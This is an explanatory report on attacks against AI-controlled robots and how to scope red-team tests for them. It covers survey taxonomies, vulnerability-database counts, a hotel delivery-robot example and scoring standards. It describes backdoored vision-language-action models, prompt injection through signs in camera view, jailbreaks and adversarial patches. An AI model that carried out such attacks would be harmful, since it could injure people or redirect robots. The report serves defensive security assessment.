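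*State Backdoor* is a useful test of all three schemes because its attack involves both poisoning the training data and moving the arm into the trigger pose on site.

| Scheme | Code for *State Backdoor* | What the code makes clear | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve surfaces | Supply chain, robot state, action interface | Poisoned data comes first, and the trigger arrives through the robot's state | Whether setting the trigger takes software access or just a hand on the arm |
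| Four layers | Foundation model, development stage, white-box | The fault is in the model, so fixing the network would not remove it | That anyone has to do anything on site |
| Timing | Training-time in one table, inference-time in another | The attack has two separate moments | Who has to act at each moment |

A factory manager would not know from any of these codes to consider the maintenance technician, the person *State Backdoor* suggests could set the pose. The white-box code is also odd, because this attacker knows nothing about the model the victim will train. Gong and colleagues count access to the training pipeline as white-box, so their code mixes the ability to write to the data with knowledge of the model.

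Each scheme has some awkward category boundaries. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* lists seven training-time attacks and eleven inference-time ones, but *State Backdoor* and *SilentDrift* appear in both lists, so the 18 rows describe 16 attacks. Gong and colleagues put *BadVLA* in the foundation-model layer and TrojanRobot, another backdoored model, in the supporting ecosystem, because they treat it as a component that robots load from an outside supplier. But a robot's owner might receive either model as a downloaded file.

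The division into twelve surfaces comes closest to showing who can write to a channel. Grouping attacks by timing is simpler and helps a developer decide when to act, but its tables list no attacks that use stolen logins, open Bluetooth links or middleware flaws.

### What the 58 attack records count

Liu and colleagues label 29 of their 58 attack records "perception" and 29 "action interfaces", but only six "middleware and networks" and two "memory and context". These groups overlap because a record can have more than one label. The 58 records have 149 labels in total, or about 2.6 each.

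The survey's coding table has no column for the entry point, but the first label in each row should usually identify it, because the labels nearly always follow the order of the twelve questions.

| Surface | Records with this label | Records that list it first |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 29 | 14 |
| Action interfaces | 29 | 0 |
| Planning and goals | 17 | 0 |
| Model, data and supply chain | 16 | 14 |
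| User instructions | 15 | 13 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 2 |
| Readable content in the scene | 10 | 6 |
| Middleware and network | 6 | 4 |
| Execution and availability | 5 | 0 |
| Robot state | 4 | 0 |
| Messages from other robots | 4 | 3 |
| Memory and context | 2 | 2 |

The right-hand column is an estimate, since the team may have sorted most of the labels by number. The result for action interfaces is still striking, because that label never comes first or appears alone. Of the 29 records with that label, ten list the supply chain first, ten perception, six user instructions, two internal reasoning and one the network.

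The classification of the network case is debatable. In that attack, someone intercepts and changes the messages between a vacuum robot and its cloud language model, including the model's commands. Altered commands come before networks in the twelve questions, so a strict reader could classify this as an attack on the action interface. The count would then be one instead of zero.

Liu and colleagues describe a "double peak" in research on perception and action, and suggest that attackers can either corrupt what the robot sees or manipulate its actions directly. Their table gives little support to the claim about direct manipulation, because in nearly all of these records the action interface is where the attack takes effect, not where the attacker gets in. When the records are sorted by first label, three groups of similar size (supply chain, perception and user instructions) account for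 41 of the 58 records.

The perception figure also falls, from 29 to 14. Six of the other 15 records start with text or objects that the robot reads correctly, so a better camera or vision model would not stop the attack. Another six start in the supply chain.

The figure for networks is low partly because Liu and colleagues left out most conventional robot security research. Only five of the 58 records are system studies that do not centre on a foundation model. The low figure for memory is better evidence of neglect, because attacks on an agent's memory are the kind of work the survey was designed to collect.

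### How much access the papers assume

Gong and colleagues record how much of the system each attacker can see. The table gives their codes for the 25 security risks in the foundation-model layer.

| Kind of risk | White-box | Black-box | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors and poisoned examples | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Jailbreaks, altered instructions and prompt injection | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Patches, textures and signs | 3 | 2 | 2 |
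| Models that learn the wrong goal | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 11 | 10 | 4 |

These 11 make up nearly half of this research, but seven are backdoors, which received this code largely because the attacker controls training, not because the attacker studies a finished model from the inside. The other four are Jones and colleagues' optimised text; the 2024 patches by Wang and colleagues; TRAP, which uses printed patches to disturb a VLA's written reasoning; and Tex3D, which puts adversarial textures on objects.

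A single code can also obscure large differences in attacker access. RoboPAIR counts as black-box here, although Robey and colleagues tested it with white-box, grey-box and black-box access. CHAI has the code "none", which Gong and colleagues use where system access is not necessary for the threat, but CHAI's attacker knew the system prompt and could query the model before making the sign.

The surveys disagree about GoBA, a backdoor that uses ordinary physical objects as triggers. Gong and colleagues classify it as white-box, while *Vision-Language-Action Safety* calls it black-box because the attacker needs no access to the model's parameters once the robot is running. Both labels are reasonable, since the first refers to planting the backdoor and the second to triggering it.

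### What the vulnerability database counts

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open database on 2 December 2026. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., it collects publicly disclosed weaknesses in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis, of data up to 16 November, found that 897 of 1,134 assessed records (79.1%) involved weaknesses that attackers could exploit over a network or from nearby, for example by Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. Only eight required someone to touch the hardware.

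That leaves 229 records. Vulnerability databases commonly sort attacks into network, adjacent, local and physical. If this one does the same, the 229 are probably local flaws, which an attacker can exploit only with a foothold on the machine, such as an account or a running program. The 897 would then combine network and adjacent flaws. That difference matters to a robot's owner, because a stranger in another country may be able to exploit a network flaw, while an adjacent flaw may be open only to somebody just outside the house.

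The headline figure is also mostly not about robots. Only 255 records are robot-specific, so at least 879 of the 1,134 must concern something else, such as drones or AI software. The results for robots alone are more informative:

| Finding | Robot-specific records | Share of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Open to attack over a network, with no login and no action by the user | 167 | 65.5% |
| Confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 | 49.8% |
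| Possible serious effects on physical safety | 81 | 31.8% |

For AI software, the share with confirmed evidence of a fix was 90%. The gap is large, but some flaws without a confirmed fix may have been fixed, because a company can repair its cloud service without publishing a notice for the database to cite. The safety figure is the group's own judgement and does not count demonstrated attacks.

The group built the database with help from VicOne, the security company behind the robot dog that punched at a flyer. VicOne's *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the group "a vendor-neutral program", but the group's description on CTFtime, a website about hacking competitions, names the researchers behind VicOne's LAB R7 as the organisers of its Robotic Hacking Village. VicOne sells protection for robots, so it benefits if robot flaws look serious. The listed flaws were already public,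 so there is little reason to doubt that they exist, but VicOne's interest is a reason to want a second opinion on the 81 safety judgements.

Much of the difference between the survey's 10% for networks and the database's 79% comes from what each collection includes, so the gap doesn't show that researchers are studying the wrong thing. An adversarial patch that fools an open research model may never enter a catalogue of product flaws, because there is no product for a company to fix. A default password on a lawnmower would not normally become a machine-learning paper.

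### Why neither count measures risk

The risk from an attack depends on how often people try it, how often it works and how much harm it does:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose attackers try an adversarial patch on ten robots a year and it works 90% of the time, while they try a cloud flaw on 1,000 robots and it works 20% of the time. The patch would succeed nine times and the cloud flaw 200 times. The patch would still have the higher success rate in a paper, and a list of attacks would count each one once. Neither the survey nor the published analysis of the database estimates the number of attempts.

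Researchers tend to study the systems that are easiest to test. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* says that OpenVLA became the main target for attack and defence studies because it is openly available. Liu and colleagues similarly attribute the many papers on perception and action to how easily researchers can build quantitative tests in those areas. They warn against reading their counts, which measure academic attention, as attack probabilities. The field is also young, with 51 of the 58 attack records dating from 2025 or the first seven and a half months of 2026. The shortage of memory studies is unsurprising, because testing whether a false memory affects a robot weeks later would take more work than adding a patch to a simulated table.

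Which flaws get disclosed depends on which robots researchers can buy and what they gain from reporting. The researcher who exposed the Shark flaw tested it on two vacuums he had bought. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme's work on the Unitree G1 earned $6,700 in bug bounties. Outsiders have fewer chances to examine a robot leased only to factories, so it may have few known flaws only because few people have looked.

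Much of the public record also comes from a few people. Laflamme co-wrote the consumer-robot study with Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues. Mayoral-Vilches also wrote a 2025 paper on humanoid robots with Makris and Finisterre, who disclosed the earlier Unitree Bluetooth flaw. If this group had spent the same time studying another manufacturer's robots, the public record might look quite different.

An older database shows that counts can depend on who keeps them. Alias Robotics' *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database* lists 236 security weaknesses in ROS 2. The company's staff contribute to ROS 2, gave it its own section and committed resources to maintaining the list. They also planned to run partly automated checks on more ROS packages, which could raise the total without any change in the software. The database lists weaknesses separately from vulnerabilities, so the 236 should not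 be read as a count of working attacks.

AI tools could have the same effect on a larger scale. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a test in which Anthropic gave its Claude models a codebase without hints, and they found 11 of 21 known historical bugs. If more people use such tools on robot software, the number of known flaws may rise sharply even as the software gets safer, because companies can't fix a flaw until someone finds it.

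Counting the machines an attacker could reach would come closer to measuring risk, although it would not show how many people try to attack them. Gong and colleagues describe a 2019 study by DeMarinis and colleagues, who scanned the internet for systems running ROS 1, the predecessor of ROS 2. Many of the systems they found had no authentication, so a stranger could have read their sensor data or published control messages.

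### Tests that stop before the robot moves

Research on conventional cyberattacks often does not test their physical effects. *CPExploiter*, a USENIX demonstration abstract by Alshammari, Kandula and colleagues, examined studies of network attacks on drones. Of these studies, 76.3% found and confirmed a software flaw but ran no experiment on whether it could cause a meaningful physical effect. Some of that group, 26.3% of all the studies, also did not describe how such an effect might happen.

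The abstract gives no sample size, but both percentages would fit 38 studies, with 29 lacking a physical test and ten lacking a description. The figures cover drones and cannot be assumed to hold for robot arms or home humanoids. They also do not mean that the untested attacks are harmless. If an attacker cuts a drone's link to its pilot, the drone might hover, land or fly into a building, depending on its fallback behaviour and where it is. A test that ends when the link drops does not show which of these would happen. *CPExploiter* traces the path from a flaw to its physical effect, using simulations and experiments with real drones.

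Papers on attacks against models can stop too early as well. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting two success rates:

planning success = tasks where the plan meets the attacker's goal ÷ all tasks

execution success = tasks where the final physical state meets the attacker's goal ÷ all tasks

If an attack produced a harmful plan in 80 of 100 tasks and a harmful outcome in 20, its planning success would be 80% and its execution success 20%. The ratio of execution to planning success, 25%, is a rough measure of how often a harmful plan leads to a harmful outcome, given the robot's skills, controller and surroundings. A paper that reported only the 80% would make the attack look four times as effective as it was.

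Sixteen of the survey's 58 attack records list a real robot as part of the test, but this label is unreliable. It is applied to Steinberg and Gal's test of spoken warnings, which was simulated, but not to *AttackVLA*, which also used a real robot arm. The count is therefore a rough guide to how often researchers saw a real robot misbehave.

### The dispute over white-box tests

Many white-box attacks rely on gradients, which measure how a small change in each part of an input would change the model's output. An attacker normally needs the model's parameters to compute them. Critics of this research argue that real attackers rarely use gradients because they have easier options.

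The disclosed product flaws fit that argument, since taking over a Unitree robot, a Shark vacuum or a Vision 60 didn't require gradients. Simple methods can also work against the models themselves, as the reworded requests to the Jackal and the Go2 showed. If attackers have easier routes, a company that spends its security budget on defending against gradient-based attacks may be protecting the wrong part of the robot.

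Researchers, not criminals, found most of the disclosed flaws, so the public record is a poor guide to what attackers do. A failure caused by an adversarial patch could also look like an ordinary one. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that attackers don't use gradient-based methods.

Defenders of white-box tests reply that attackers can often get the knowledge these tests assume. Gong and colleagues list eight representative VLAs and mark five as public, one as partly public and two, RT-2 and Gemini Robotics, as closed. A model labelled closed may still be accessible. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* marks π0.5 as not open, yet Pan and colleagues had access to all of its parameters when they attacked it. Some models are also derived from public ones, and patches made using one public model disrupted two models derived from it.

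A product flaw could supply the same knowledge. Someone who bought a robot and gained root access might be able to copy its model, if the model runs on the robot and not in the cloud. They could then design a patch and use it against another robot of the same type without joining that robot's network. None of the disclosures described above includes such a theft, but root access to robots that anyone can buy makes it plausible.

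Another advantage of white-box tests is that an attacker who knows everything about a model can do whatever a less informed attacker can, so a model that withstood every possible white-box attack would withstand the weaker ones too. But no experiment tries every possible attack, so although a successful attack proves that a weakness exists, a failed one may mean only that the researchers chose the wrong method. π0-FAST, for example, scored well against optimised text but failed against patches made with far less access.

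The assumption of full access is harder to justify for defences. Six of the seven security defences that Gong and colleagues list in the foundation-model layer need white-box access, and the seventh needs partial access. A robot company that reaches its model only through a closed interface could not apply any of them.

The importance of a white-box result therefore depends on the reader's situation. A warehouse operator whose control page is open to anyone on the network should secure that page before addressing white-box attacks. A developer about to publish a VLA's parameters can't reasonably ignore these attacks, because publication gives every attacker the access they require.

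## How to scope a red-team test to a real deployment

A red team attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before somebody else does. Scoping the test means choosing the attacks that somebody could carry out against one robot in one place. No team has time to try every published attack, and many would be wasted effort on any particular robot. For example, there is no point testing typed jailbreaks if the robot's users can only press buttons.

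### Matching attacks to attackers

Microsoft's AI red team, in *Lessons from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), recommends starting with the harm a system could do and working back to the attacks that could cause it. A team testing a robot might first write down that the robot must not hit anyone, block a fire exit or hand a parcel to the wrong person. The team can then work through five steps.

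1. List the input channels of the robot as built. The maker's documents are a start, but the team should also examine the machine for radios, ports and network services. The undocumented remote-access service in Unitree's Go1 would not have appeared on a list drawn from the manual.
2. Name the people who can write to each channel at this site, and when. A cleaner who is alone with the robot every night has far more opportunity than a visitor who passes it once.
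3. Record the authority of each channel.
4. For each attack family, list everything the attacker needs. This includes a channel with enough authority, knowledge of the model, equipment, time on site, the number of attempts and anything that has to happen beforehand.
5. Keep the family for an attacker position only if someone in that position meets every requirement.

The last step is a simple test on two sets:

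keep family F for position P only if R(F) ⊆ A(P)

R(F) is the set of everything the attack family requires, and A(P) is the set of everything a person in that position has. R(F) ⊆ A(P) means that every item in R(F) is also in A(P). Suppose an attack needs an object in view, a copy of the model and 1,000 trial runs. A visitor who can supply only the object does not meet this condition, however easy the object is to supply.

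The third step is the easiest to get wrong, because the authority a maker intends can differ from what the software enforces. A maker may intend that signs never change a delivery, but a sign may still change one if the planner reads text in its camera images and nothing outside the model checks the plan. Telling the model to ignore signs does not enforce this, since some notes in Samarakoon and colleagues' sorting test worked despite such an instruction. A team that recorded only the intended authority would remove scene-based prompt injection from its list without testing it.

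### A delivery robot in a hotel

A hypothetical hotel robot illustrates the steps. It carries food and parcels from reception to guests' rooms. It has no microphone, and its touchscreen has four buttons and no keyboard. Its cameras send images to a planner in the cloud, a closed vision-language model that chooses among a few skills, such as driving to a door, taking the lift and waiting. An onboard controller, which the planner cannot override, uses LiDAR to stop the robot for obstacles. The robot shares the guests' Wi-Fi.

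| Channel | Who can write to it | What its content can change |
|---|---|---|
| Touchscreen | Anyone beside the robot | Whether it waits, returns or calls reception, and whether the compartment opens if the person has a delivery code |
| Cameras | Anyone who can put something in view | The planner's choice of skill and destination |
| LiDAR | Anyone who can stand in the way or aim a laser at it | Whether the robot stops or goes around |
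| Staff app | Reception staff with a login | Deliveries, the map and forbidden zones |
| Link to the cloud planner | The robot's maker, or someone with its keys | Every skill the robot uses |
| Maintenance page on the Wi-Fi | The maker's technicians, with a password | All settings |
| Planner updates | The model supplier | How the planner responds to every input |

The team compares four attackers. A guest stays three nights and can order as many deliveries as they like. A passer-by spends a few minutes in the lobby. A person on the Wi-Fi sits in the café next door and never sees the robot. The model supplier trains the planner but never visits the hotel.

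| Attack family | What it requires here | Guest | Passer-by | On the Wi-Fi | Model supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | A way to send the planner one's own words | No | No | No | No |
| Scene-based prompt injection | Readable text where the cameras will see it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Adversarial patch | An object in view, and the planner's model or a close relative to test it on | Worst case | Worst case | No | No |
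| Camera or LiDAR interference | Equipment within range and time to use it | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Flaws in network services | A connection to the hotel's Wi-Fi | No | No | Yes | No |
| False messages on the cloud link | A connection to the Wi-Fi and the link's keys | No | No | Worst case | No |
| Backdoor | Control of the model or its training data, and a trigger that will reach the robot | No | No | No | Yes |

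A family marked "Yes" goes on the main test list for that attacker. "Worst case" means the attacker lacks one requirement that a leak or a failed protection could supply.

The guest and the passer-by have the same entries, but the tests for them should differ. A guest can tape up a sign, order a delivery, watch what happens and improve the wording for the next delivery, but a passer-by gets perhaps one attempt. The team might allow ten deliveries per trial when it plays the guest, and one attempt with a prewritten sign when it plays the passer-by.

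A guest who joins the Wi-Fi holds two positions, so the team has to read both columns together and look for attacks that require both positions. A backdoor also depends on access, because its trigger has to appear in the hotel. A guest would eventually bring in a red suitcase, but an accomplice would have to bring in a particular printed symbol. A full scope would also have a column for staff, since a thief could edit the map with a receptionist's stolen login.

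### A family ruled out and brought back

The team rules out jailbreaks because nobody can send the planner their own text. It should still spend a few minutes checking that the touchscreen has no hidden keyboard or settings menu. If it has neither, the hotel would learn nothing about its robot from more jailbreak prompts.

If the maker then adds a text box for guests' questions and sends what they type to the planner, jailbreaks go back on the main list for both guests and passers-by, because anyone beside the robot can now send text to the planner. If the box appears only after someone enters a delivery code, jailbreaks go back on the list only for guests.

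The maker could also send the questions to a separate model that cannot use any of the robot's skills. A jailbreak might then produce a rude reply on the screen, which the hotel may want to test for, but testers would have no movement to test. The touchscreen looks the same in all three designs, but the test scope differs because it depends on who can use the text box and what it can change.

### The worst-case list

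Model parameters and keys sometimes leak, and a closed planner may turn out to descend from a public model. The team keeps a separate list of attacks that depend on such failures, and each entry names the failure that would make the attack possible. For the hotel's adversarial patches, the entry would be "someone obtains the planner's parameters or identifies the public model it descends from".

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, publishes ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Full AI Model Access* explains that someone with a leaked copy of a model can prepare and check an attack offline, where the owner can hardly detect it. The hotel might therefore have no warning before an adversarial patch appeared in a corridor.

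An attacker doesn't always need a leak. MITRE's *AI Model Inference API Access* notes that many products use the same model through a paid interface and share its weaknesses. If the hotel's planner were a model that anyone could rent, a passer-by could test a sign on it at home and then need only one attempt in the lobby. Renting the model wouldn't reveal its parameters, but it would allow more testing than a short visit does.

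Worst-case tests are worth running, especially when a failure could injure someone, but their results belong in a separate table. If testers who held the planner's parameters succeeded 90% of the time, the hotel would know how often an attack might succeed if those parameters leaked, but not how often a guest would succeed today.

### Reporting each stage

Suppose the team plays the guest and puts up signs to send the robot to a door of the attacker's choice. In 100 trials, the planner produces the attacker's plan 60 times, and the robot reaches that door 18 times. Planning success and execution success, the two measures that Liu and colleagues recommend, are then 60% and 18%.

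A breakdown explains the gap:

| Attacker's door | Trials | Planner chose it | Robot reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the same floor as the delivery | 50 | 30 | 18 |
| On another floor | 50 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 18 |

When the door was on another floor, the lift's controller rejected every trip because the floor did not match the delivery. On the same floor, a housekeeping trolley blocked the corridor in 12 trials and the robot abandoned the trip. The lift check is a deliberate safeguard that someone can maintain, but the trolley was there by chance. With clear corridors, the same-floor rate could have been as high as 30 in 50, or 60%. A hotel that saw only the 18% figure would not know that the lift check provided most of the protection.

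Liu and colleagues also recommend recording whether the model accepted the attacker's intention and whether it produced an action the robot could carry out. For the hotel, those records would distinguish a planner that was unaffected by a sign from one that tried to follow the sign but chose a skill the robot lacks. A software update could add that skill and remove the obstacle to the attack.

The team needs to know how the robot behaves with no attack. It should also run trials with an ordinary sheet of paper in place of the sign, because any new object might disrupt the planner. If the robot went to the attacker's door in two of 100 such trials, the words on the sign would account for about 16 of the 18 percentage points.

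Clean performance also matters when the team tests a defence. Suppose hiding all text from the planner cut the attack's execution success from 18% to 3%, but also cut completed deliveries from 95% to 80% because the robot could no longer read room numbers. Both rates would fall by 15 percentage points, but since most deliveries involve no attacker, few hotels would accept that. Liu and colleagues would also measure false stops, delays, how often people have to step in and how often the robot recovers.

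Each result should include what the attacker needed: the number of queries, the privileges, the on-site work and any access to the model's internals or suppliers. For the sign, the record might be "one guest, no knowledge of the model, ten deliveries, a printer and two hours". A patch with the same 18% success rate would concern this hotel much less if it required a stolen model and a month of computing.

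**Number of trials.** If an attack succeeds in 18 of 100 trials, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 12% to 27%. A short run of failures is weak evidence that an attack doesn't work. If it fails in all of 10 trials, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true success rate is still about 26%. If it fails in all of 100, the limit is about 3%.

### Safe test conditions

Liu and colleagues propose three levels of testing. Testers start in a simulator because it allows many repeatable trials. They then check whether the attack still works with real cameras and sensors, and only then run it on a moving robot. For dangerous tests, Liu and colleagues recommend safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

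In the hotel, the team could close one corridor at night and use a padded dummy in place of a guest. The emergency stop should not depend on the Wi-Fi, the staff app or the planner, since the team may be attacking all three. The team also needs written permission from whoever runs the cloud service, because the hotel can consent only to attacks on what it owns. If a test login gives access to robots in other hotels, the testers should stop there and confirm the problem on a second robot of their own.

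They should also make sure they can restore the robot afterwards. IOActive describes a 2018 demonstration in which ransomware on SoftBank's NAO and Pepper robots disabled the factory reset. Keeping a clean copy of the software and rehearsing how to install it would protect the hotel if the test left the robot unusable.

Safety measures can change the test result. A robot running at half speed sees a sign for longer and has more time to correct itself, so its execution rate may be higher or lower than at normal speed. The test report should state the speed.

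### What existing scoring systems record about access

The best-known way to rate a software flaw is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a non-profit association of security response teams. *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) sets out the current version, which NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, supports. An analyst records whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, from an adjacent network or radio link, through local access, or only by touching the system. The analyst also records whether the attacker needs an account and whether another person has to do something for the attack to work.

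None of the four routes in CVSS covers an attacker who puts up a sign in a hotel corridor, because that person doesn't touch the robot, connect to it or run anything on it. A team that used CVSS as a checklist would therefore miss the robot's cameras as a way in. This is hardly a defect in the standard, since CVSS rates flaws in software.

CVSS also deliberately leaves out the attacker's knowledge. FIRST tells analysts to assume the attacker knows the vulnerability perfectly and has advanced knowledge of the target. This makes scores comparable, but they don't distinguish a guest from someone with a leaked model.

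CVSS version 4.0 gives little weight to flaws that require physical access. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4 Equivalence Set EQ1* shows how it combines the attack route, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether another person must take part into three levels. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network, with no account and no help, gets the highest level, while one that requires touch always gets the lowest. FIRST reasons that more people can attack over a network than can touch a device. An exposed port on the hotel robot would get the lowest level, even though every guest walks past it.

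The Robot Vulnerability Scoring System (RVSS), described in *Towards an open standard for assessing the severity of robot security vulnerabilities* (Mayoral Vilches, Gil-Uriarte and colleagues, 2018), weights physical access by where the robot is deployed. CVSS version 3 gives physical access a weight of 0.2. RVSS keeps that weight for isolated robots but raises it to 0.4 where only staff can reach the robot and to 0.62 in public places. All else being equal, an exposed port would score about three times as high for ease of attack in a hotel lobby as on an isolated production line.

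RVSS can also lower a score. A flaw in some small educational robots falls from 9.1 under CVSS to 7.7 because an attacker would usually have to be on a nearby network in a home or another restricted space. However, RVSS is based on CVSS version 3, and the paper is inconsistent in places. For example, it lists the weight for a robot's internal network as 0.4 but uses 0.2 in a worked example. The physical categories in RVSS also require contact, so they don't cover the sign either.

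CVSS and RVSS treat injury differently. FIRST allows analysts using CVSS to count human safety among the consequences of a flaw. CVSS 4.0 also has a supplemental safety label, which doesn't change the score. CERT/CC's *Safety* defines the label as "present" or "negligible" according to the harm the flaw could do to people or the environment. RVSS adds possible harm directly to its impact score and gives harm to people more than twice the weight of harm to the surroundings.

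OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, has a newer system for AI agents called AIVSS. In version 0.8, OWASP starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to ten features of the agent, including autonomy, memory and the use of sensors:

score = [C + (10 − C) × F/10 × T] × M

C is the CVSS score and F is the total for the ten features, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1. T depends on whether working attacks exist, and M on the strength of the protections. If a flaw in the hotel robot had a CVSS score of 5, the features totalled 6 and T had its default value of 0.97, the result would be 7.9 without protections. Strong protections would set M to 0.67 and lower the result to 5.3. AIVSS accounts for a flaw mattering more in a machine that acts on its own. But the ten features describe the robot, so any difference between a guest and a supplier as the attacker can affect the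 result only through the CVSS score.

### Threat catalogues and vehicle ratings

MITRE's ATLAS comes closer to describing the hotel's attackers. It describes access to a model as a range from full knowledge of the model's internals to access to the place where the model collects data. The technique *Physical Environment Access* covers access to that place, so it applies to the sign in the corridor. *AI-Enabled Product or Service* covers people who reach a model indirectly by using a product, as a guest does.

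Putting knowledge and write access on one scale is misleading for a robot, because they are separate requirements. The model supplier has full knowledge but cannot put anything in the corridor, while the guest can put things there but lacks that knowledge. A team that uses ATLAS should record knowledge and write access in separate columns.

EMB3D, also from MITRE, covers devices with built-in computers. The user lists a device's properties, such as its hardware, network services and firmware, looks up the threats linked to each, and checks whether the device is protected against them. MITRE suggests that security testers use it to scope their assessments. It would help the hotel's team with the first step of the procedure, because looking up a radio or a debugging port would give the team a list of threats it might not have considered. The team would have to add people and corridors itself,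 because they are not properties of a device.

Carmakers have the closest match to the procedure. ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for vehicle cybersecurity, includes a method that rates an attack's feasibility by the time, expertise and equipment it needs, the knowledge of the target it requires, and the window of opportunity. Unlike CVSS, it rates knowledge separately from opportunity. The method then adds the five ratings together. The total is useful for ranking possible attacks, but it can hide a requirement that the attacker cannot meet, so the hotel's team should rule out impossible attacks before rating the rest.

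| Tool | What it records about access | What the hotel's team would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS 4.0 | Network, adjacent, local or physical route, account, another person's action | Objects in view, and the attacker's knowledge |
| RVSS 1.0 | The same kinds of route, with public, restricted and isolated physical access | Objects in view, and changes since CVSS 3 |
| AIVSS 0.8 | A CVSS 4.0 score and ten features of the agent | The attacker's position |
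| ATLAS | Model internals, paid interface, product or physical surroundings | Who at this site has each kind of access |
| EMB3D 2.0.2 | Device properties that make a threat possible | People and surroundings |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Time, expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment | A rule for attacks with a missing requirement |

### Routes that nobody listed

A serious objection to a narrow scope is that it can miss an attack route nobody expected, and some of the worst flaws in robots were surprises. Azdoufal, a customer using a game controller, found the DJI Romo flaw by accident, and a list of likely attackers would not have included someone like him.

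Testing every known attack would not solve this, since the longer list would also miss any unlisted route. It would also weaken each result. A team with time for 500 trials could test 50 attacks ten times each or five attacks 100 times each. If an attack never worked, 100 trials would put its success rate below about 3%, while ten trials would only put it below about 26%.

It is better to set aside perhaps a fifth of the time for testers who have not seen the scope. They get the robot and permission to look for anything. IOActive argues that AI tools such as CAI have cut this kind of work from weeks to hours. A hotel shouldn't expect the same results from an untrained employee, but open-ended searching probably takes less time than it did. If the testers find a new channel, the team adds it to the first step and repeats the other four.

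Microsoft's lessons support both halves of this approach. The advice to understand what a system can do and where people use it favours scoping. Microsoft also warns that red-teaming is different from running a benchmark, that automation can widen coverage but people remain crucial, and that the work is never complete. One case in the paper involved an outdated video-processing component, an ordinary software flaw that a team looking only for attacks on the model would have missed. The paper also notes that attackers don't need gradients to break an AI system, so the hotel's team should try a plain sign before it designs an adversarial patch.

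The team should also write down why it ruled out each family, giving reasons that someone can check later, such as "no microphone" rather than "unlikely".

### Changes that should reopen the scope

The scope describes the robot on the day the team examined it. The team should go back to it when any of these change:

- **Inputs.** The maker adds a microphone, a text box, a sensor or a radio.
- **Authority.** The robot gains a skill, such as opening doors, or the planner gains control over something that only staff could change before.
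- **The model.** The maker switches to another planner or installs an update, even if the inputs stay the same.
- **People and places.** The hotel sends the robot into a public bar, hires an outside cleaning company or moves the robot to another network.
- **Attackers' requirements.** Someone publishes the model's parameters, or a new attack needs ten attempts where older ones needed thousands.

The last kind of change is easy to miss because nothing happens in the hotel. If a researcher identified the public model the planner was derived from, adversarial patches would move from the worst-case list to the main one. Watching one catalogue for updates isn't enough. MITRE's *Version History* shows that the June 2026 release of EMB3D improved the website and left the listed threats unchanged, although researchers published many new attacks on robots that year.

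Developers can automate some of the repeat tests. The Robot Report's *VicOne releases free NVIDIA Isaac Sim cybersecurity extension* (2026) describes a free add-on that runs attack scenarios on a developer's own robot model in NVIDIA's simulator. VicOne recommends repeating them whenever models, software, sensors, communications or control paths change. It also studied failed attempts from a hacking contest, because these can reveal untested control paths. The article mostly repeats the company's own claims. Some attacks on real robot arms have also done far more damage than their simulated versions. A simulator is an easy way to notice that an update has changed something, but a pass in simulation would not justify skipping the corridor test.

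### What EU law requires

European law requires makers to address many of these risks but does not prescribe a particular red-team test. Since August 2025, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required internet-connected radio equipment to avoid harming networks and, if it handles personal data, to protect privacy.

The Cyber Resilience Act covers products with digital elements more broadly, and its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. A maker that learns of attackers actively exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A flaw that only an authorised red team has exploited does not trigger this duty. Most of the act's other requirements apply from 11 December 2027, when makers will have to assess cybersecurity risks, test their products' security regularly and handle vulnerabilities throughout a support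 period.

From 20 January 2027, the Machinery Regulation will require control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could create a hazard. A maker therefore has to decide which attempts are foreseeable, and a written list of attackers, channels and requirements would help it explain that decision.

These duties fall mainly on the maker, but under the Machinery Regulation, a business that substantially modifies a machine, physically or digitally, can take on the maker's obligations. If the hotel replaced the planner with its own and the change created a new hazard that required extra protection, the hotel might have to meet the safety requirements itself.
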